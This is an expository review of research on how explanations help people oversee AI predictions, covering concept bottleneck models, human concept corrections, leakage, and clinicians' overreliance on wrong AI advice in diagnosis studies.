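*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) rejects the argument itself. It holds that verifiability matches usefulness only to the extent that the explanation directly reveals the true answer. An explanation can also help because it is correlated with the truth. For example, an overseer might learn from experience that the model usually overprices flats when bathrooms account for most of the price. The overseer can then lower the next such price even if they can't verify what the flat is worth.

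This objection is enough to reject the word "only". It is less certain that it matters in practice, because the paper is concerned with how much an explanation could improve decisions in theory. The overseer in the example needs to have seen the real prices of many similar flats. Participants in the flat experiments had seen ten real prices before the test, and seeing the weights still made their corrections worse.

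### Length, features or verification cost?

Of the three, verification cost best predicts whether people catch errors in these experiments. The number of features affected how well people could guess the flat-price model's output but had little effect on how well they corrected its mistakes. More lines and terms slowed readers of the alien rules without making them less accurate. In the mazes, two explanations of the same route led to different amounts of overreliance when one was easier to check.

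However, the evidence that ease of checking matters has a gap, because the maze researchers chose explanations they expected to be easy or hard to check and did not report how long each check took. A stronger test would measure checking time with one group of people and use it to predict how many errors another group catches.

The effort of checking also does not explain everything. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies in which an AI suggested either the shortest path through a network (264 people) or corrections to short texts (210 people). Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. Leaving out part of an explanation should make checking harder, so the simple formula predicts more overreliance. The researchers thought a gap would force people to think for themselves. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point to an earlier study in which forcing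 people to think also made them reject more of the AI's right answers.

A complete explanation of a model covers what determined its output, so it may also leave out evidence that the output is wrong. To correct the flat prices, people needed to notice the odd ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, which neither version of the model took into account. Hiding the weights helped them correct the model, although it did not make a price any easier to verify. Similarly, the AI gave too little weight to the criticism in the film review.

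Adding the missing evidence sometimes makes an explanation longer but quicker to check. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find which exit has the shortest route from the start. If the AI draws only the route to its chosen exit, the person still has to solve the maze for the other two, but if it draws the shortest route to each exit, the person can just compare them. Fok and Weld predict that only the longer explanation would let the person and the AI together do better than either alone, but they did not test this.

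## Concept bottleneck models: how many corrections a prediction needs

People in the maze experiments could reject the AI's path but could not redraw it. With a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the overseer can edit the explanation, which is a list of concepts. The list is complete by design because the model's answer depends only on those concepts. A shorter list gives the overseer less to inspect but leaves the model with less information to predict from.

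### From input to concepts to answer

A CBM has two parts. The first, *g*, takes an input *x*, such as a photo or a message, and predicts a list of concept values *c*. The second, *f*, computes the answer *y* from that list:

*c* = *g*(*x*), then *y* = *f*(*c*)

After an intervention corrects some of the values in *c*, *f* runs again on the mix of predicted and corrected values. The intervention doesn't change *g* or *f*, so it repairs only that one answer.

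Suppose the gas company replaces its word-counting sorter with a CBM that has six yes-or-no concepts. The first part gives each concept a probability and rounds it to 1 or 0. The second part adds up the weights of the concepts that are present. A positive total sends the message to Damage claims, and a negative one sends it to Billing. For the message about the broken gate, the model has these values:

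| Concept | Weight | Predicted probability | Rounded value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a bill or payment | −1.0 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Disputes an amount | −2.0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Complains about reminders | −0.5 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports damaged property | +2.5 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions company staff | +0.5 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks for compensation | +1.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The total is −1.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −1.0, so the message goes to Billing. Only the value for damaged property is wrong. If the overseer changes it to 1, the total rises to 1.5 and the message moves to Damage claims. If the overseer then wrongly decides that the customer is also disputing an amount, the total drops to −0.5 and the message goes back to Billing.

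### Knees and birds

An intervention curve shows how a model's accuracy changes as someone replaces more of its predicted concept values with the true ones. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports such curves for two tasks.

The first task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The model's typical error (root mean square) was a little over 0.4 of a grade, about the same as for an ordinary neural network without concepts. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error to about 0.3.

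The second task was to name the species in bird photos, with 200 possible species and 112 attributes such as wing colour. The CBMs were wrong on 20% to 24% of photos before any correction, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. Here the researchers filled in related attributes together, so one question about wing colour covered all the wing-colour attributes. It took several questions to improve accuracy substantially. The researchers asked the questions in random order and note that many were probably irrelevant to the bird in the photo.

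The corrections in these curves include every concept that someone fills in, even those the model already had right. The bird models got only about 3% of attributes wrong, or three or four per photo, so most of the work is finding the errors.

Training *f* on true concept values instead of predicted ones made the X-ray model do better once all ten concepts were filled in, but slightly worse with no corrections. A designer who looks only at uncorrected accuracy may therefore choose a model that is harder to correct.

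### Which concept to check first

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules for choosing the next concept. Applied to the gas company's message, four of them give these results:

| Rule | What it checks first | First concept for this message |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any concept | Any of the six |
| Most uncertain | The probability closest to 0.5 | Damaged property |
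| Most influential | The largest weight × probability, ignoring the sign | Bill or payment |
| Largest expected change | The concept whose true value is likely to move the answer most | Damaged property |

The influence rule starts with the bill because 1.0 × 0.98 is more than 2.5 × 0.35. It tends to skip concepts that the model has wrongly judged absent, which is the error the model made on this message.

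On the bird photos, halving the error took 43 corrected attributes in random order but 12 when the most uncertain were corrected first. The advantage was smaller when each question covered a whole group of attributes: of the 28 groups, random order needed 11 and uncertainty order needed 7. No rule was best everywhere. On a set of skin-disease images, starting with the concepts with the largest expected change worked best, though its lead over random order was smaller than on the birds. Starting with the concepts that the model had most wrong did exceptionally well on every dataset, but a real overseer couldn't use that rule because it requires knowing the true values.

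Some rules also take more computing. Shin and colleagues give the cost of the expected-change rule as:

cost = one run of *g* + (2*k* + 2) × one run of *f* + *n* × one human check

Here *k* is the number of concepts and *n* is the number a person checks. Random order and the uncertainty rule need only one run of *f*. The extra runs hardly matter if a human check takes far longer than a run of the model, and the researchers expect this in practice. They also found that sharing a total number of checks across a batch of photos works better than giving every photo the same number, because hard cases can then have more.

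*Measuring What Matters* subtracts human checks from the work a model saves. Its models classified Sudoku boards as valid or invalid, using 27 concepts (one for each row, column and block), and passed uncertain boards to a person. The work saved was the share of boards the model classified minus the average share of concepts that people checked. On blurry images, a standard CBM classified 58.8% of boards without help. With up to three checks on each uncertain board, it classified 70.6% and saved 66.6% of the work. When people could check all 27 concepts, it classified 88.5%, but the work saved was still 66.6% because the extra checking offset the gain.

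Another approach is to fix the order of the concepts before training. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, rank concepts by how much each reveals about the answer, with a penalty for repeating what earlier ones reveal. After "red breast", for example, beak shape comes next instead of "red chest". The overseer works down the list in blocks of growing size and stops once the answer is right, a procedure they call lazy verification. They show that the expected number of checks can then grow only logarithmically with the number of concepts.

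That result depends on how quickly the chance of needing further checks falls. If each level of the list has twice as many concepts as the one before, the chance of having to go that far must halve each time for the result to hold. On the bird photos, Chen and colleagues estimated that this chance is multiplied by 0.96. If that factor applies to levels, as in their theorem, the number of checks grows almost in proportion to the length of the list.

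A more basic problem with the stopping rule is that the overseer must be able to tell when the answer is right. CBMs are most useful where people can recognise a wing colour but not the species, and those people wouldn't know when to stop making corrections.

### One correction that changes several concepts

In a standard CBM, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even closely related ones. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that uses the partly corrected list to predict the remaining values, without overwriting anything the person has filled in. The uncertainty rule then picks the next concept from the updated list.

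| Target | Concepts filled in without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: 93.9% of answers right | About 24 | About 16 |
| Animals: 98% of answers right | 19 | 12 |
| Birds: concept error cut to a tenth | 23 | 11 |
| Animals: concept error cut to a tenth | More than 60 | About 16 |

The paper's claim that realignment can save over 70% of interventions comes from the last row, which measures how well the model predicts its concepts. An overseer who only needs the right species should expect the saving for the final answer, which was about a third and still substantial.

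Realignment adjusts other concepts based on which ones usually occur together. At the gas company, most people who report damage may also ask for compensation, so correcting the damage concept would raise the predicted probability of a compensation request. The customer with the broken gate only wants the reminders to stop, so the update would make that probability less accurate. A mistaken correction would also spread to related concepts.

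Newer models build the links between concepts into their structure. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) arrange concepts in a hierarchy, so that switching off "animal" also switches off "dog". Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat concept scores as jointly normal variables. When someone corrects a single concept, the expected score of a related one moves by:

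(covariance of the two ÷ variance of the corrected one) × (corrected score − predicted score)

Unrelated concepts have a covariance of zero, so correcting one doesn't change the other. On animal photos, the first few corrections made the model's concept predictions slightly worse, and the predictions recovered only with more corrections.

### Fewer concepts or more?

Chen and colleagues trained one model that can answer from the first 8, 16, 32 or more concepts on its ranked list. This allows a direct comparison of short and long explanations on the bird photos:

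| Concepts used for the answer | No corrections | First 16 filled in | First 32 filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.9% | – | – |
| 16 | 63.2% | 88.7% | – |
| 32 | 71.8% | – | 98.5% |
| 112 | 73.2% | 83.0% | 91.9% |

Without corrections, the model did nearly as well with 32 concepts as with 112, but 8 were far too few. After someone filled in the first 16 concepts, the model was more accurate using only those 16 than using all 112. The researchers attribute this to the full version having to combine definite values with uncertain predictions. For an overseer with time for 16 checks, the short list is better both to read and to correct.

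The number of concepts needed varies widely between tasks, though. On another image collection, with 256 concepts, the same kind of model was right 35.4% of the time with 32 concepts and 94.6% with 128. The choice of concepts matters too. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that picks a small set of concepts important to a program's decisions. After corrections, programs using these concepts scored 87% higher than the alternatives in a grid game, but only 0.5% higher in a boxing game.

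Adding concepts can raise or lower a model's accuracy before anyone corrects them. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), models with flexible formulas for *f* became more accurate with more concepts, while models limited to Boolean rules, which combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not", became less accurate. *Chat-CBM* (2025) also notes that some models use hundreds or thousands of concepts, which makes it impractical to find one worth changing.

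Designers can keep a large set of concepts but limit how many count towards each answer. This limit is called the number of effective concepts (NEC). *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 71.1% on four image benchmarks with an NEC of five, about 2.5 points above the best earlier CBM.

They also explain why a long list of concepts without such a limit can be meaningless. With enough concepts, a linear *f* can undo whatever *g* did and give the same answers as an ordinary network, even if *g* computes its "concepts" at random. The model would be accurate, but the overseer would be reading a long list of concepts that have nothing to do with their names.

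#### Information hidden in the concept values

A milder form of the same problem is called leakage. Many CBMs pass unrounded probabilities to *f*, and these can carry information that the concept's name doesn't suggest. For example, a gas company's model might learn to give "reports damaged property" a value of 0.35 for messages about gates and 0.30 for messages about fences. The model can use that difference, but the overseer can't see what it means, and changing the value to 1 erases it.

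*Measuring What Matters* shows that correcting a model's concepts can make its predictions much less accurate. The researchers trained models to sort cartoon robots into two types, and in one version a program had labelled the concepts. The standard CBM was right 71.9% of the time before corrections and only 53.6% after the researchers replaced every concept with its true value. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when they instead rounded the model's own concept predictions to 0 or 1. Rounding didn't change any concept from present to absent or the reverse, but it removed the decimals the model had been relying on.

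Leakage can also make some corrections lower a model's accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), leaky models became less accurate partway through a series of corrections, while models trained to limit leakage improved with each correction.

Some designers deliberately add a separate hidden channel to make up for missing concepts. When Marcou and colleagues cut the list of bird attributes from 112 to 22, the accuracy of a standard CBM with rounded values fell from 69.6% to 47.9%. Their own model, which added 20 hidden variables, reached 68.2% with the short list and over 90% once someone had filled in all 22 attributes. With 500 hidden variables, however, filling in the attributes made almost no difference unless the researchers had trained the model to respond to corrections. Without that training, a person could fix every visible mistake and still get the same wrong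 answer.

#### Concepts that nobody listed

The robot experiments also provide some of the clearest evidence for the completeness hypothesis. A robot's type depended partly on whether its feet were pointy or flat. In one version, the concept list included only the six foot shapes in the training images, although the test images had four more. For robots with the new feet, the model was right 77% of the time after someone filled in every listed concept. With a list that described feet only as "pointy" or "flat", it was right 91% of the time. This list was also shorter, with 7 concepts instead of 12.

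Removing an unreliable concept can do similar damage. The model could detect a robot's knees no better than chance, so when the researchers stopped it from using them, it became more accurate before corrections. But knees were also the concept that most often needed correcting. Filling in every concept improved accuracy by about 8 points for the model that still used knees and by only 1 to 2 points for the one that didn't, leaving the model with knees more accurate. Dropping the weakest concept to shorten the list would therefore have removed the most useful one to correct.

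### A corrector who is always right

Most intervention curves involve no people. A program copies the true value from the dataset into the model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* acknowledges that its bird results are optimistic for this reason. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) goes further by adding the top-ranked concept for the correct class to each image's caption. This raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on images from the classes the model most often got wrong, but a person would already need to know the correct class to choose that concept.

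The standard bird data has a related flaw. Because the original labels were unreliable, researchers usually use a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. Most black terns in the photos have black underparts, but some have white ones. Shin and colleagues point out that the simulated corrector enters "black" for all of them. A person looking at a white-bellied tern would enter "white", which is true of the photo but may lead the model to predict the wrong species. With shared labels, a few dozen true values also nearly identify the species, which helps explain the 98.5% in Chen and colleagues' results.

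Even a careful person may not know what to enter when part of the bird is out of view. Some researchers mark the hidden attributes as absent. When Shin and colleagues did this on photos where the model had predicted every concept correctly, the error rate rose to more than seven times its original level.

*Measuring What Matters* compared an always-right corrector with two fallible ones, on a robot model with seven well-chosen concepts:

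| Corrector | No corrections | Up to 1 per robot | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time on each concept | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, right about 80% of the time overall | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The simulated expert helped most when it made only one correction, probably because the first check usually went to a concept the model was bad at, while later checks replaced predictions that were already right. An expert who is right 80% of the time would answer all seven questions correctly for only about 21% of robots (0.8⁷). The language model made no more mistakes overall than the expert, but many of them were on the knees, where the CBM most needed help. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful its corrections will be.

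According to *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), models that gain more from right corrections also lose more from wrong ones. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) deliberately entered wrong values for bird attributes. Models trained on clean labels tolerated a few such errors, but models trained on faulty labels lost much more accuracy. Faulty training labels also limited how much correct values could help. With every attribute filled in correctly, accuracy was 99.8% for a model trained on clean labels and 53.1% for a model trained on labels of which the researchers had flipped 40%.

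The curves also leave out the effort of reading. They show how many concepts someone filled in for each photo, but an overseer doesn't know which photos the model got wrong, so they have to check them all. Suppose a model misnames 24 birds in 100. By Shin and colleagues' figures, checking the 12 most uncertain attributes of every photo would halve the errors. That is 1,200 checks to fix 12 birds, or 100 checks per bird, which would take more than eight minutes at five seconds a check. Filling in all 112 attributes would remove all 24 errors, but it would take 11,200 checks, or about 467 per bird.

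## People correcting concepts in images and emails

Real people can check a concept in less than five seconds, but they also overlook a lot. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested 125 people recruited online, using a model that names the kind of scene in a photo, such as a bedroom. For each of ten photos, three groups ticked the concepts they could see, from a list of 8, 16 or 32 depending on the group. The screen showed a score for each of four possible scenes, based on the ticks, and participants had to say which scene the model had chosen. A fourth group saw ten example photos for each scene instead of concepts.

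| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photo | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Concepts in the photo that people ticked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Model's choice predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the groups with concepts, the last row shows how often a person's ticks gave the model's scene the highest score. The researchers used only photos where perfect ticks would have put that scene on top, so every miss came from a ticking mistake. People took 2.7 times as long with 32 concepts as with 8, and their predictions were no better. They spent about 1.4 seconds on each concept instead of 2.2, and overlooked more of those present in the photo.

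The researchers advise showing people no more than 32 concepts, a limit based mainly on participants' stated preferences. Participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model's predictions, then chose which they preferred. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. The results don't show that performance drops sharply beyond 32, because nobody did the ticking task with more than 32 concepts, and people already overlooked more with 16 than with 8. The researchers also note that developers debugging a model may accept a longer list than other people.

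Participants in this study never saw the model's own concept values, so they had nothing to correct.

### Six concepts, with and without editing

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people did see those values. The experiments used only six concepts, partly because of the findings on long lists. In the first, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as time pressure and a request for a reply. In the second, 342 people classified photos of sparrows as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows, using concepts such as a striped chest and a white throat.

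The researchers divided people into four groups. One had no help, one saw only the model's answer, and one saw the answer and the six concepts, with the detected ones in blue. The last group saw the same display but could also click on a concept to switch it on or off. Each person judged ten items, two of which the model had classified incorrectly. Nobody learned whether their answers were right, but the five most accurate people in each group received a £5 bonus.

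| Help | Emails, all | Birds, all | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The three figures marked "about" follow from the other bird results and could be off by four or five points.

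On the emails, all three kinds of help made people more accurate. On the birds, only the two groups with concepts did clearly better than people with no help. But averaged over all items, adding concepts did not clearly improve on showing people the model's answer alone in either experiment.

The groups differed in how well they handled the model's errors, which the averages don't show. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for people who also saw fixed concepts. This difference was barely statistically significant. The group with no help and the group with editable concepts fell in between, and neither differed clearly from the other groups.

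The bird results suggest the opposite. People with concepts seem to have done better because they accepted more of the model's right answers, not because they caught more of its wrong ones. People with no help did best on the birds the model got wrong, but each person saw only two such birds, and none of the differences between the groups on them was statistically significant. The email and bird results may differ because most people have some idea of what a fraudulent email looks like and can notice when the concepts don't support the answer, while few know these sparrows well enough to do that.

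The researchers also excluded many more people from some groups in the bird experiment than from others. They excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, including 196 who had failed at least one attention check. Of those 196, 130 were in the group with no help and only 9 were in the group with editable concepts. The people left in the group with no help were therefore probably more attentive than those left in the other groups, which would make the model's help look less useful than it was.

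### Who edited the concepts, and did it help?

| Group with editable concepts | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept values that people edited | 22% | 33% |
| Right concept values that people edited | 9% | 5% |
| People who never edited anything | 31 of 87 | 30 of 86 |
| Accuracy on items with an edit | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items without an edit | 83% | 79% |

People chose what to edit fairly sensibly, especially in the bird images, but they left most of the wrong values uncorrected. Even those who edited at least once left about half of the wrong values in the bird images and two thirds in the emails. By contrast, the simulated correctors used to produce most intervention curves never miss a wrong value they check.

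About a third of the people who could edit never did. When the researchers left these people out of the bird results, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. Accuracy rose from 60% to 65% on birds the model got wrong, and from 89% to 91% on birds it got right.

Part of this gain may come from self-selection. The researchers assigned most participants to groups at random, but people chose whether to edit. Leaving out those who didn't edit probably removed the less motivated people from one group but not from the others. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because leaving out the same kind of people did not produce a similar gain on the emails.

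Their own statistics make this reply less convincing. They compare the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) with the odds for people who had no help:

| Odds compared with no help | Everyone who could edit | Only those who did |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1.65 times | 2.04 times |
| Birds | 1.98 times | 2.69 times |

The odds therefore rose on the emails too, by about two thirds as much as on the birds on a logarithmic scale. But people were no more accurate on the emails whose concepts they edited than on the ones they left alone, as one would expect if people who edit are simply more careful.

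The evidence that editing itself helped is better for the bird photos. Among people who edited at least once, the odds of a right answer were almost three times as high on the photos they edited as on those they didn't. This comparison accounts for differences between people, so the gap cannot be due only to careful people editing more. But people chose which photos to edit, and they may have chosen the ones where the bird's features were easiest to see.

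Bogani and colleagues suggest that editing is most useful when people find the task hard and can easily recognise the concepts. The bird task fits both conditions better than the email task. But correct concept values also improved the bird model much more than the email model. The bird model classified all 59 test photos correctly when given the true value of every concept, compared with 81.4% when it used its own predictions. The email model was right 93% of the time with the true values and 92.3% with its own. Even correcting every concept could barely have improved the email model's overall accuracy, so the emails were a poor test of whether editing helps.

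Wrong concepts can also make people reject a right answer. On birds that the model classified correctly, when people couldn't edit the concepts, they tended to follow the model less often as more of the concepts were wrong. This didn't happen when people could edit them. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and no photo in it had more than two wrong concepts. Still, it suggests that showing concepts can cause underreliance, and that letting people correct them may prevent some of it.

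Everyone who saw concepts in these experiments saw six, so the experiments compare less information with more, and fixed concepts with editable ones, but not a short list with a long one. They also didn't measure how much time the concepts added. To test the effect of length, researchers would need to ask people to edit lists of, say, 6, 16 and 32 concepts for the same birds, and give each group the same total time.

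### Fixing errors or testing the model

People sometimes edit a model's concepts for reasons other than fixing a mistake. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied how people use CBMs in two tasks. In one, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology looked at ten photos of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless growth. Their CBM used 22 concepts and was right on 70% of the photos. In the other, 104 people, most of them university staff or students, played 15 games of blackjack, with a CBM suggesting moves in all but the first. Half had a model that was 99% accurate in tests, and the other half had one that was 81% accurate.

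All the doctors and half of the blackjack players could edit concepts with a slider from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The researchers counted an edit as error correction if the person changed the concept only once and set it to at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. They counted all other edits as attempts to explore how the concept affected the model's answer.

| | Edits | Fixing errors | Exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
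| Doctors | 93 | 48 | 45 |
| Players with the accurate model | 84 | 11 | 73 |
| Players with the less accurate model | 159 | 72 | 87 |

The division is rough, since someone might also move a slider to 1 just to see what happens. But it makes sense that people with the less accurate model spent more of their edits on fixing errors. As in the experiments with emails and birds, many people who could edit never did (5 of the 12 doctors and 29 of the 52 players). Only 14 of the doctors' 93 edits and 29 of the players' 243 changed the model's answer.

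The doctors made fewer edits as they worked through the photos. The players gradually stopped editing concepts that the model had right, but kept making about two edits at a time to concepts it had wrong. Furby and colleagues conclude that people first explore the model and later edit only where they need to. They accept that some of the decline may be due to the novelty wearing off, but that would not explain why edits to wrong concepts held steady. If their account is right, a short experiment will overstate how much effort editing takes, because people are still learning how the model works.

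The edits usually made the concept values more accurate, but they rarely improved the model's answers. The main exception was the less accurate blackjack model. The researchers suggest that the answers rarely improved because people and models rely on different concepts to reach them. Another reason may be that people changed some values just to test the model and never changed them back. The doctors reversed only 11 of their 93 edits, and a value entered out of curiosity still affects the model's final answer.

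Seeing the concepts did help the blackjack players. With the accurate model, players who saw the concepts but couldn't edit them chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the suggested move. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Letting players edit the concepts didn't clearly improve their choices further. In one group with the less accurate model, players who edited chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who didn't, but the group had only 13 people and the comparison has the same self-selection problem as the bird results.

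Some of the doctors also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the model's concept predictions. They made only 11 of the 93 edits, and they were right on 82% of the photos, compared with 75% for the doctors without maps. A fuller explanation may therefore reduce the need to explore by editing, but with so few doctors the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Bogani and colleagues also criticise the blackjack study for using sliders for concepts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth 10, because people may not have known what a value in between meant.

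### When people enter the wrong value

Some of the "wrong" values that participants left alone may have looked right to them. Two members of Bogani's team separately labelled the test items, using the definitions that participants had seen, and agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. Whether an email has an "operational tone", for example, is partly a matter of opinion.

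In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to describe two bird photos each, covering 28 features such as wing colour and beak shape. For each feature, participants dragged bars to show how likely they thought each option was. Most people's confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well, although a few were far off. On average, people rated unlikely options too low and likely ones too high, often rounding to 0 or 100. When the researchers entered these answers into models, some answers corrected a wrong species prediction and others made a correct prediction wrong.

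Letting people mark a concept as uncertain can limit the damage from a mistaken edit. In the gas company's CBM, wrongly marking a disputed amount as present lowered the corrected total for the message about the gate from 1.5 to −0.5, which sent it back to Billing. If the overseer is unsure and can enter 0.5 instead of 1, the total falls only to 0.5 and the message stays in the right folder.

This works only if the model can handle values between 0 and 1. Collins and colleagues found that models trained only on definite values gained much less from uncertain corrections than from certain ones. Training on uncertain values partly fixed this, but too much uncertainty in the training data made the models worse. Words such as "probably" don't solve the problem, because somebody has to turn them into numbers. In an older set of bird labels, people had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably"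 or "definitely", and the number the researchers chose for "probably" sometimes greatly affected the model's accuracy. Asking people for probabilities also takes more of their time.

Another way to limit mistakes is to ask people only about the concepts where they are most likely to help. Park and colleagues found that faulty training labels mainly reduce accuracy on a small share of concepts. After they flipped 20% of the labels, the model was right 66% of the time on the most affected concepts and 99% of the time on the others. The model also tends to be most uncertain about these affected concepts, so the researchers recommend checking the most uncertain concepts first.

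That rule ignores how reliable the person is. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to choose, for each concept, between predicting the value itself and asking a person. A wrong value costs 1 whoever supplies it, and every question to the person costs a further amount, λ. For a single concept, the best policy is to ask when:

chance that the model is wrong > chance that the person is wrong + λ

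Suppose the gas company's overseer gets 15% of concepts wrong and λ is 0.10. The overseer should then get questions only about concepts that the model has more than a 25% chance of getting wrong. For the message about the gate, the only such concept is damaged property, at 35%. The overseer answers one question instead of six, and a right answer moves the message to the correct folder. If the overseer gets 30% of concepts wrong, the limit rises to 40%, so the overseer gets no questions and the message stays in Billing.

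The researchers tested the method on bird photos with a simulated person, whose mistakes they based on how unsure real people had been about each feature. Asking this person about concepts made the model no better at naming the species than a version that never asked. The method still worked well on some photos, such as one of a sparrow partly hidden by grass. The model asked about only 5 of 112 concepts, and the answers changed its prediction from the wrong species to the right one.

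To learn when to defer to an overseer, the model needs examples of that person's answers, and a new overseer may make different mistakes. The deferral rule also penalizes mistakes about every concept equally, even though at the gas company a mistake about damaged property changes the total by 2.5 points and one about company staff changes it by only 0.5.

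## Clinicians given fuller or shorter reasons for wrong advice

In most studies of clinical decision support, a system suggests a diagnosis or a dose, and the doctor either accepts it or decides on something else. An explanation can help the doctor notice that the advice is wrong, but because there are no concepts to edit, the doctor must rely largely on their own skill to correct it.

### Two explanations for dizzy patients

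*The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) compared a fuller explanation with a sparser one. The researchers knew that Kulesza and colleagues had advised making explanations sound and complete without overwhelming people, but they also saw a risk that explanations would make clinicians trust a system too much.

Their participants worked in primary care and had no special knowledge of balance disorders. Each received facts about fictional patients on slips of paper, typed them into a program and saw a suggested diagnosis. The program was a mock-up whose diagnoses the researchers had chosen in advance. Four of the eight diagnoses were wrong, though each wrong one shared some symptoms or test results with the right one. Participants knew that the program could make mistakes.

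Below the diagnosis, the fuller version listed all the relevant facts from the patient's history, symptoms and examination, while the sparser version listed only the examination results. For example, only the fuller version mentioned that one patient had vertigo when she rolled over in bed.

| | Fuller reasons (4 people) | Sparser reasons (3 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
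| Right diagnoses rejected | 1 of 13 | 3 of 12 |
| Right decisions overall | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |
| People whose trust in the program rose | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

The two groups made the right decision about equally often (57% and 58%), but people with fuller reasons overrelied on the program more, while people with sparser reasons rejected more good advice.

The interviews suggest why. Both groups drew conclusions from the lists about how the program reasoned, although no such reasoning process existed. People with the fuller list took it as a sign that the program had up-to-date medical knowledge and reasoned as they did. One of them accepted a wrong diagnosis after saying, "The system knows more than me." People with the sparser list assumed that the program had ignored the patient's history and symptoms, so they trusted it less.

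The fuller list also repeated facts the clinician had just typed in and included nothing that counted against the diagnosis. It therefore gave people more reasons to agree but hardly made the diagnosis easier to check. Participants asked for findings against the diagnosis, the weight of each finding, the medical link between the findings and the disease, and other diagnoses to rule out.

A percentage next to each diagnosis, meant to show the program's confidence, had little effect. Participants accepted 21 of 26 diagnoses with a high percentage and 18 of 26 with a low one. Four participants didn't understand what the percentage meant.

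The study was very small and mainly qualitative. The paper describes eight participants but gives results for seven, one of whom completed only four cases, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. Differences between individuals could easily have produced the pattern. One person with fuller reasons accepted all four wrong diagnoses, and one person with sparser reasons accepted only one. If these two had swapped groups and made the same decisions, the fuller group would have accepted 8 of 15 wrong diagnoses and the sparser group 10 of 12, reversing the result. The interviews are better evidence than the counts because they show how a longer list could plausibly persuade people without informing them.

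### Wrong advice on chest X-rays

Larger experiments leave little doubt that wrong advice misleads clinicians, but few vary how full the explanation is. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short description and written advice. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two.

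Human experts wrote all the advice, but it was labelled as from an AI for some participants and from an experienced radiologist for others. The experiment varied this label and whether the advice was right, but not the explanation. The label had no clear effect on accuracy. Radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as from an AI, but they were no better at resisting it.

| Diagnoses when the advice was wrong | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine |
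|---|---|---|
| Both right | 28% | 17% |
| One right | 44% | 41% |
| Neither right | 28% | 42% |

On average, radiologists made the right diagnosis in about half of the cases with wrong advice, and the other doctors in about 38%. Gaube and colleagues describe those who got neither case right as "susceptible" to wrong advice, but two cases are too few to identify such people. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, about a quarter would get both wrong by chance, which is close to the 28% who did so in the experiment. The experiment also had no group without advice, so the results don't show how many of these patients the doctors would have diagnosed correctly by themselves.

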